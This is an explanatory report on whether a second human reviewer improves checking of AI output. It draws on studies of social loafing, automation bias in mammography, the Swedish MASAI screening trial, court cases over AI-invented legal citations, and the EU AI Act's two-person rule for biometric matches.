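Whether the team ends up more reliable depends on how the effort of checking, *c*(*m*), rises as each person's probability of missing the error, *m*, falls. Suppose that checking consists of repeated looks, each with the same chance of catching an error that earlier looks missed. If every look takes the same effort, *c*(*m*) is proportional to −log *m*, and the team's probability of missing the error, *m*ⁿ, is the same for any number of checkers *n*. Two people divide between them the looks that one person would have made. If each further look is more tiring, a pair makes more looks in total than one person and catches more errors. But if the early looks take the most effort, because a reader has to understand a document before checking it, the pair can catch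 fewer errors than one person.

The model assumes that people calculate how much effort to make, but people can also loaf because they misread each other. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people in an unclear situation assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned. The worker and the colleague could each notice an odd figure in the market summary and keep quiet because the other has not mentioned it.

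People can also do more in a team than alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research in which people worked harder to make up for a weak partner. A person's effort therefore depends partly on how good they think the other checker is.

### Sagan's argument against adding more people

The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) against adding a third and a fourth checker when two are not reliable enough. He argued that adding guards at American nuclear sites, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 11, could make the sites less secure.

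Sagan gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan summarises. The first is that an extra component can bring down the whole system. A third or fourth engine protects an aircraft if the others stop, but it could also catch fire. Similarly, an extra guard might secretly be working for the attackers. The second reason is shirking, the guards' version of social loafing. The third is *overcompensation*, in which people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

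Cymek and colleagues report that Sagan calculated the effect of shirking by assuming that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Two or three people would still be better than one, but a larger team would be worse. For example, if each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points, the checker who catches 70% of errors alone would catch 55% in a pair, and the pair would catch 80% together. Three people would catch 40% each and 78% together. Four would catch 25% each and 68% together, which is less than one person's 70%.

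The 15% is an assumption, and the Berlin experiments tested only pairs, so they don't show whether effort keeps falling as a team grows. Matthew Bunn made a similar point about guards in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replying that Sagan's arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Sagan accepted this. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation of a guard force, infiltrators could make extra guards backfire. Shirking mostly wasted effort and made infiltration more damaging, and overcompensation caused no backfire by itself. The simulation used no real data on guards, so it tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not how often these problems occur.

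A worker who used to catch 70% of a chatbot's errors might overcompensate for a colleague's review by no longer looking for them. If the colleague also catches 70%, the firm is no better protected than before.

### When one person checks after another

In office reviews, the worker usually finishes the draft before the colleague sees it. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied this sequential arrangement in two experiments, which Cymek summarises in the 2024 paper. Participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In the *blinded* version, the second person did not see the first person's verdicts. In the *non-blinded* version, the second person saw them, and the first person was highly reliable.

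Blinded checkers made as much effort as people working alone, whether they went first or second. In the non-blinded version, the first checkers kept up their effort, but the second checkers verified far fewer chemicals and missed more defects. They did not use the time they saved to do more of their other task, for which they alone were responsible. In both versions, pairs found more defects than people working alone, so loafing reduced the benefit of a second check but did not remove it.

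Cymek's two newer experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 simulated breast X-rays for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of the images. The first experiment had 60 participants and was blinded. In the second, which had 57 participants and was not blinded, the second checkers saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but actually followed a script. The script marked every E in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter.

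| | Person alone found | Pair found |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded, all images | 40% | 71% |
| Non-blinded, last quarter only | 36% | 67% |

Pairs did much better than people alone in both experiments, and about as well as expected from two people searching independently. They also raised more false alarms, although these were rare. Blinded pairs averaged 3.0 in 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone. The computers were not really connected, so a pair's score combines what two people found without ever seeing each other's work.

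The second checkers in the non-blinded experiment spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first checkers and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second checkers was statistically significant, though the gap between first checkers and people working alone narrowly missed significance. The first checkers may have worked harder than usual because they knew a partner would see their marks. Cymek suggests that second checkers loafed less than in 2022 because they had no other tasks, though a colleague in an office usually has some.

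The first checker's record also seems to matter. Cymek describes an earlier laboratory study in which people checked a document for errors. Those who followed a highly reliable checker spent less time and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable one did not. In another study, researchers told some second inspectors that the first inspector, who found only 66% of the flaws, was highly experienced. These second inspectors found as many flaws as those who were not told this. People seem to respond more to the quality of work they see than to a colleague's reputation.

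### Leaning on a machine

A reviewer can also come to rely on an AI that is nearly always right. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked after a robot, which appeared to inspect their boards first and marked the defects it found. The others worked alone while the robot appeared to inspect different boards. On the shared boards, the robot found every defect in the first three quarters of the task, then missed five. Students who worked after the robot missed an average of 1.7 of those five, about twice as many as students working alone, who missed 0.8.

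Both groups uncovered nearly all of each picture, took their time and rated their own effort as high. The researchers suggest that students with the robot moved the viewing window over the boards as usual but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a record of who opened a draft and for how long might not show whether they read it carefully.

The students were still useful. The robot found 94.8% of the 96 defects by itself, and the 3.3 more defects the students found would bring the total to about 98%. Less attentive reviewers can be worth having when they catch errors that nobody else would.

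In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues use the term *algorithmic loafing* for going along with a machine's recommendation out of reluctance to analyse it. Someone reviewing a colleague's AI-assisted work could loaf in two ways, by trusting that the chatbot got the figures right and that the colleague checked them.

### Keeping each person's effort up

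Individual feedback has the best experimental support. Cymek's 2018 result supports it, as does *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), which found that people who shared the monitoring checked less and missed more surprise failures, and that expecting individual feedback reduced this effect. Cheng's model suggests that feedback may work because people who answer for every error they personally miss, even if a colleague catches it, have as much reason to look as someone working alone.

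Feedback requires knowing which errors each person missed, and in ordinary work nobody may find out. Cymek describes a partial solution used by airports, which insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage to keep screeners finding the real ones. A firm could plant wrong figures in some of its chatbot drafts, record who finds them, and remove the rest before anyone uses the draft. This would also show whether each reviewer stays above the break-even rate. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors when working alone but only 9 of 20 when sharing the job, a second reviewer with the same results adds nothing.

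A simpler option is for each person to record the errors they found before seeing the other's list, as in the blinded experiments, where neither checker loafed. The comparison with non-blinded checking is imperfect, because the two were tested in separate experiments and the non-blinded second checkers had an unusually reliable partner. Separate records also let the firm see what each person contributed, which it needs for feedback.

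Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough to make them check more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) had pilots who fly with computerised displays ("glass cockpits") work through scenarios in which the automation made mistakes. Making some pilots more accountable than others had no significant effect on performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors.

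The second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers could not assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checking. Pilots who had checked carefully may also have found it easier to say that they felt accountable. The researchers looked for this pattern after their main comparison had failed, so it is more likely to be due to chance than a result they had predicted would be. This study gives little reason to think that a firm could make reviewers check more just by requiring their signatures.

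Asking people afterwards what they checked is not a reliable safeguard either. When the pilots described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer could sincerely but wrongly report having compared a figure with its source.

### From instruments to fluent text

Checking a chatbot's text takes more effort than checking a gauge. The students in the flight simulator knew the gauges were always right, so they could check the aid's instructions at a glance. A reviewer who doubts a chatbot's figure for Brazil's population has to find a source and decide whether to trust it. That extra effort gives people more reason to leave the check to someone else. A chatbot also gives reasons for its answers, while the simulator's aid gave only instructions. In the South American population experiment, explanations made people more willing to accept wrong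 answers.

Other differences could make loafing less of a problem with text. The Berlin participants had only seconds for each diagnosis while doing two other tasks, whereas a reviewer can often set aside half an hour. Reviewers of a text can also contribute different knowledge, since one may know the Brazilian market and another the firm's accounts. In research on social loafing, people loaf more when their contributions duplicate each other, so reviewers who know they bring different knowledge should have more reason to check.

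The document-checking study is the closest match to reviewing a chatbot's draft, since its participants read text for errors and made less effort only when the first checker was reliable. It suggests that the risk of reviewers making less effort will grow as chatbots improve and their drafts contain fewer mistakes. Effort is also harder to see in reading than in the chemical plant study, where participants had to open two readings and the computer logged every click. A firm could make it more visible by asking reviewers to write down what they compared each important figure with. A colleague can tick a box beside "two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil" without thinking, but has to look at the numbers to write "213 million out of 430 million".

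## Required second checks in medicine, law and regulation

An office worker can usually choose whether to show a chatbot's figure to a colleague, but some professions and laws require a second check. Many breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and from December 2027 EU law will require two people to confirm certain biometric matches before anyone acts on them. American federal courts hold lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file, even if a colleague or a chatbot wrote it, but don't require a second person to check it.

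### Double reading and arbitration

In *double reading*, two radiologists each examine a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and decide whether to call the woman back for more tests. If they disagree, the case usually goes to *arbitration*, in which a third radiologist or a small panel reviews the images and decides. Programmes differ on whether the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

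Arbitration is like the step in the earlier calculations where every dispute is taken to a reliable source. It cannot catch a mistake that both radiologists make, and an AI that shows both of them the same wrong suggestion could make such mistakes more common.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly AI suggestions affect individual radiologists. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

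| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made little difference when the AI's suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. The right and wrong suggestions in the table were for different mammograms, so some of the gap between them could arise because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to rate. The difference between experience levels is harder to explain that way, because everyone rated the same images.

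The radiologists worked alone, so the experiment did not test whether a second reader would have caught their mistakes. By a rough calculation, at least one of two very experienced radiologists would give the correct rating 70% of the time if both saw the same wrong suggestion and otherwise made independent errors. For two inexperienced radiologists, the figure is 36%. The real figures would probably be lower, because the two radiologists' errors would be correlated.

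### Fewer radiologists in the Swedish screening trial

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two screening procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read the higher-risk ones while one radiologist read the rest. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

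Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, reported the main results. The most important measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening has found nothing, either before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Some grow after the screening, and others were already there but the radiologists missed them.

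| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates amount to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to count an increase of up to 20% as "non-inferior", and the upper end of the interval is just below that limit.

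The trial therefore gives good evidence that AI-supported screening does not lead to many more interval cancers, but it does not establish that screening with AI leads to fewer. The 12% reduction reported in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

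The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Together with the interval cancers, it implies that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and about 260 without. Finding more cancers that would never have caused harm can also raise sensitivity, without benefiting the women. That is less of a worry here because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for *in situ* ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and more often stay harmless.

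An earlier analysis, which ecancer summarises, found that the radiologists' screen-reading workload fell by 44%. If double reading takes two readings per examination, a 44% cut leaves about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten examinations were read by only one radiologist.

The trial does not show whether a second reader adds anything once a radiologist has AI, because its two groups differed in two ways. Only one group had AI, and most examinations in that group had one reader instead of two. To find out whether a second reader corrects an AI's influence on the first, researchers would have to give every radiologist the AI and randomly assign examinations to one reader or two. Comparing single and double readings within the AI group would not answer the question, because the AI sent the riskier cases to two readers.

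MASAI is better evidence for consulting selectively, which depends on recognising the hard cases in advance. The AI's risk score seems to have done this well enough. The danger is that the AI gives a low score to a woman with cancer, and no second radiologist reads her mammogram. This may have happened to some women, but not often enough to cause a large rise in interval cancers.

The MASAI result may not apply to chatbots, because the doubt a chatbot expresses can be a poor indicator of whether it is wrong. The MASAI system also performed one narrow task, and researchers could check its scores against later diagnoses. A firm that wanted its chatbot to decide which answers a colleague should check would first have to test how well it makes that decision.

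### When an AI gives the second opinion

In other medical research, the doctor answers first and the AI provides the second opinion. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings: knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart recordings and three kinds of endoscopy. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. The AI was right about 80% of the time in at least five of the settings.

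The advice raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1), although the paper's abstract gives the gain as 2 points. The improvement ranged from 1 point for knee scans to 9 for spinal X-rays. The spinal study had only seven participants and 12 images, so its large gain is the least certain.

When the AI disagreed with them, participants kept their own diagnosis 72% of the time. The pooled estimates imply that when their diagnosis was right, they resisted the AI's wrong advice about five times in six, but they accepted only about a third of the corrections that would have fixed a mistake.

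This looks like the opposite of the mammography result, in which radiologists often accepted wrong suggestions. One likely reason is that Cabitza's participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The veterinary radiologists who answered first also seldom changed their minds. But the studies used different tasks and measures, so the order of answering may not explain the whole difference.

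Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for "appropriate reliance", which averaged only 28%. The score is low partly because, when the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as a success only if the doctor's confidence then rises. A doctor who was already completely confident cannot score on such a case, even though nothing went wrong. Accuracy and the two rates of switching are easier to interpret.

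Doctors may resist a colleague's corrections too, since people generally give their own first answer more weight than advice. Combining the answers by formula avoids this problem because nobody has to change their mind. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined more than 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from doctors with the answers of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Doctors and models made different mistakes, and doctors often had the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

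The physicians judged the cases without seeing the models' answers, so their opinions were independent, the kind that help most according to the probability calculations. The result shows how much accuracy such opinions can add, but it does not show how much of that gain a doctor would get by consulting someone. Better models would also leave fewer mistakes for physicians to correct. Written cases omit much of what a colleague can contribute at the bedside, such as noticing a symptom that nobody wrote down.

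### How invented citations passed through two law firms

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A chatbot can invent such a decision, with a plausible name, date and quotation. To catch this, law firms *cite-check* documents, looking up each decision to confirm that it exists and supports the point. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who presents a document to a federal court to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law.

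In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, several lawyers handled a brief with invented citations, and none caught them before filing. The sanctions order from the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) comes with sworn statements from three of the lawyers, so readers can trace the citations from person to person.

On 7 April 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to manage part of the case, asked both sides for a short extra brief. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A senior partner at Ellis George was preparing for a trial due to start on 14 April, so he wrote an outline using three AI tools: CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI research tool and Google Gemini. On 9 April he emailed it to two lawyers at K&L Gates without telling them that he had used AI.

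An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief from the outline. He also did his own research and checked the cases he found, but he did not check those in the outline, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. A K&L Gates partner read the draft on 12 April and commented on the general argument. The next day, the Ellis George partner approved a revised version and said his firm would finalise and file it.

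| | Knew about the AI | Checked before filing | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis George partner | Yes | None of the citations | The people drafting the brief would check them |
| K&L Gates associate | No | The cases he had found himself | Ellis George had already checked the outline |
| K&L Gates partner | No | The general argument | Ellis George would check the citations before filing |

The firms filed the brief on 14 April. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner found some of the arguments persuasive, so he looked up the decisions to learn more. He could not find one of them, and another did not contain a long passage quoted in the brief. He emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m.

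That email gave them a second chance to check everything, but they replaced only the two citations Wilner had mentioned and submitted a revised brief about two hours later, with around half a dozen AI errors still in it. The associate had confirmed the replacements, but one was an Arizona decision cited for a sentence about California courts. The K&L Gates partner later said he had thought the problem was probably limited to those two citations and had come from trouble formatting and uploading the document.

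The next day, Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, asked whether anyone had used AI, and told one of the senior lawyers to review every citation. All three then checked the whole brief and found more mistakes, including another case that did not exist. Wilner threw out the plaintiff's extra briefs, denied her request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He called the affair "a collective debacle" and did not punish any lawyer individually.

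Three lawyers had read the outline, but nobody had independently assessed its citations. Social loafing may have played a part, but the sworn statements fit the simpler explanation that the lawyers never agreed who would check the citations. Each had a reasonable-sounding belief about what someone else would do, and a single question would have revealed the misunderstanding.

Telling the others about the AI might have prompted that question. Wilner wrote that sending the material without disclosing its origin put the other lawyers at risk, and the associate said he had seen no sign that AI was involved. But disclosure may not have been enough. The Ellis George partner knew about the AI, had read the California State Bar's guidance on it and understood that he had to check its sources, but did not. Nothing in the statements suggests that he kept quiet to avoid looking lazy or incompetent,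 as some workers do.

K&L Gates already had an AI policy, which blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had completed training. The policy did not cover AI-written text that another firm sent by email. A rule that someone must open every cited case would have covered both the lawyers' own use of AI and text they received from other firms.

These accounts come from people facing sanctions, who had reason to present themselves well. Wilner accepted the accounts, which agree on the main events but differ slightly on the outline's purpose. Ellis George described it as an overview not meant as a guide, while both K&L Gates lawyers took it for a detailed outline of the brief. That misunderstanding could have led each side to expect the other to check.

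### Other ways a legal check fails

Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner used ChatGPT to write part of a filing. She knew other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer said he did not consider reviewing the cases part of his final review. When the other side reported an invented case, he argued that it was one bad citation out of 58. The other side then identified 14 places where the cited cases did not support the filing's claims. In December 2025 the court ordered the firm to pay $50,000 and the partner to pay $10,000.

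In both cases, the lawyers treated the first known error as isolated. An invented citation is a reason to suspect everything else from the same source, because whatever produced it may have produced other errors. A colleague who finds one wrong figure in a chatbot's draft should likewise check where the other figures came from.

A second check can also fail if the errors it finds aren't properly corrected. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a Louisiana case in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had made the mistakes, to correct them instead of opening the court decisions, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented.

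Repeated AI review can also miss invented citations. *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes a New York lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases it cited did not exist. After he filed more false citations, the court entered judgment against his client. *A Spoonful Of Sugar* (Sugar, 2026) mentions a person without a lawyer who consulted four AI platforms and still filed four invented citations. These cases cannot show how often AI review fails, because errors caught before filing never reach a court.

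Some judges now require people to disclose their use of AI. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that one in Pennsylvania requires them to identify the AI-written parts of a document, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation. Such a rule could help inside a law firm as well as in court, because whoever signs the certificate has to ask colleagues whether they used AI, a question nobody at K&L Gates asked.

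In KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), the legal journalist Joe Patrice predicts that AI will be built into so much software that lawyers would have to label everything. If he is right, labels would no longer help readers choose which documents to check. The certificate would still be useful, because citations need checking whether or not AI produced them.

### What the count of court cases leaves out

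The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains the most systematic count, a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It lists court decisions in which someone relied on AI-invented material. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a company that analysed the data. KIOS had reported just over 1,200 in early April, so the database grew by about five cases a day.

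The total does not show how often review by colleagues fails, mainly because if a colleague catches an invented case before filing, there is no court decision and so no entry. The database also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed or wrote about. Many entries involve people without a lawyer, who may have had nobody to ask.

The public count of court filings with invented citations could rise even while checking improves. Suppose lawyers write 1,000 drafts with invented citations in one year and colleagues catch 90% of them, so 100 reach a court. The next year there are 2,000 such drafts and colleagues catch 94%, so 120 reach a court. To measure how well review works, firms would have to record the false citations they remove before filing.

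### Two people to confirm a biometric match

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to risk, explicitly requires a second human check for one kind of system. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems and have what they need to stay aware of automation bias. Paragraph 5 is stricter for one kind of system. In the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 14*, nobody may act on an identification by such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

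The rule covers *remote biometric identification*, which identifies people by comparing their face or another physical or behavioural trait with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The European Commission gives the example of comparing a security camera picture with a database of pictures from the internet. The rule does not cover *biometric verification*, which confirms that someone is who they claim to be through a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone recognises its owner. The Commission also reads the rule as excluding a camera used to spot banned fans at a stadium entrance, because people have to step in front of it to get in.

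The two-person requirement also has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the rule's practical effect will depend heavily on how often lawmakers use the exception.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed it along with other rules for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for this group of systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that some systems already on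 the market will also have a grace period.

Article 14(5) requires two people to verify the match, but it does not require the second to be blind to the first's verdict. The word "separately" suggests that each must verify the match themselves, but someone could do that after seeing that a colleague has already confirmed it. Both people will ordinarily know the AI's answer too, since the match is what they have to verify.

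Recital 73, an introductory passage that helps to interpret the law, confirms that the requirement is fairly easy to meet. The text that Mishcon de Reya reproduces allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and both may work for the same organisation. It also says that the requirement should not create unnecessary burdens and that automatic log entries could be enough to record the separate verifications, although such entries can show only that two people pressed "confirm", not that either compared the faces.

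An invented example shows how much blind checking could matter. A system scans 100,000 faces, including those of 50 people on a watch list. It recognises all 50 and wrongly matches one in every 1,000 of the others, or about 100 people. Two thirds of its matches are therefore wrong, even though it misjudges few faces. Suppose a person checking alone confirms 20% of the wrong matches and 95% of the right ones.

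| | Wrong matches confirmed, out of 100 | Right matches confirmed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 48 |
| Two people who judge independently | 4 | 45 |
| Second person copies the first half the time | 12 | 46 |
| Second person always copies the first | 20 | 48 |

An independent second person prevents 16 wrong confirmations but also loses about two correct ones. If the second person copies the first person's answer half the time, the benefit is cut in half. The benefit would also shrink if the same lookalikes fooled both people, which is likely because the system selects faces that resemble each other.

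An organisation could go further than the law requires by hiding the first person's verdict until the second has recorded theirs. It could also show each person the camera image beside several similar faces from the database, without marking the system's choice. Either step would make the second judgement more independent, but neither would help with omission errors, when the system fails to recognise someone.

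### How the three kinds of check differ

The settings differ in what the second person sees, what they know about the AI and what happens when they disagree.

| | Swedish screening trial | *Lacey* brief | Article 14(5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Two radiologists for riskier cases, both with AI support | Later readers worked from the first lawyer's outline | Separate verifications, not necessarily blind |
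| AI use disclosed | Yes | Only one lawyer knew | Yes, since the check concerns the system's match |
| Time | AI sorting frees radiologists' time | Five days from outline to filing | No minimum |
| Original evidence | Radiologists read the mammogram itself | Court decisions were available, but nobody opened the disputed ones before filing | No explicit duty to examine the original images |
| If the checkers disagree | A further look in standard double reading | No agreed procedure | No action |

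Whether a check requires looking at the original evidence may matter most. A second radiologist can hardly read a mammogram without looking at it. A lawyer can spend hours improving a brief's structure and wording without opening any of the cited cases, and still feel that they have reviewed the brief. Confirming a face match falls between the two, because the images may be on the screen but a person can press the button without looking at them carefully.

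Disclosing AI use matters more where people normally take a colleague's work on trust, as the K&L Gates lawyers did, than where they examine the evidence anyway. But knowing that AI was used is not sufficient protection. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues knew they were seeing an AI's suggestions and still followed many of the wrong ones.

Lack of time does not fully explain the *Lacey* failure. The lawyers had five days, and looking up all 27 citations would have taken four and a half hours even at ten minutes each. The Ellis George partner blamed haste before the deadline, but several people had already handled the brief by then. The lawyers had only two hours before they submitted the revised brief, and asking for an extension would have been most useful at that point.

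The response to disagreement should depend on which mistake is worse. Letting one reviewer block action makes sense for a face match that could lead to a wrongful arrest. The same rule would be dangerous in breast screening, because one radiologist's careless reading could prevent further tests and delay treatment. Sending the case to a third reader avoids giving either radiologist a veto. Looking up the court decision can settle a disagreement over a citation, as when Wilner searched for a case and found that it did not exist.
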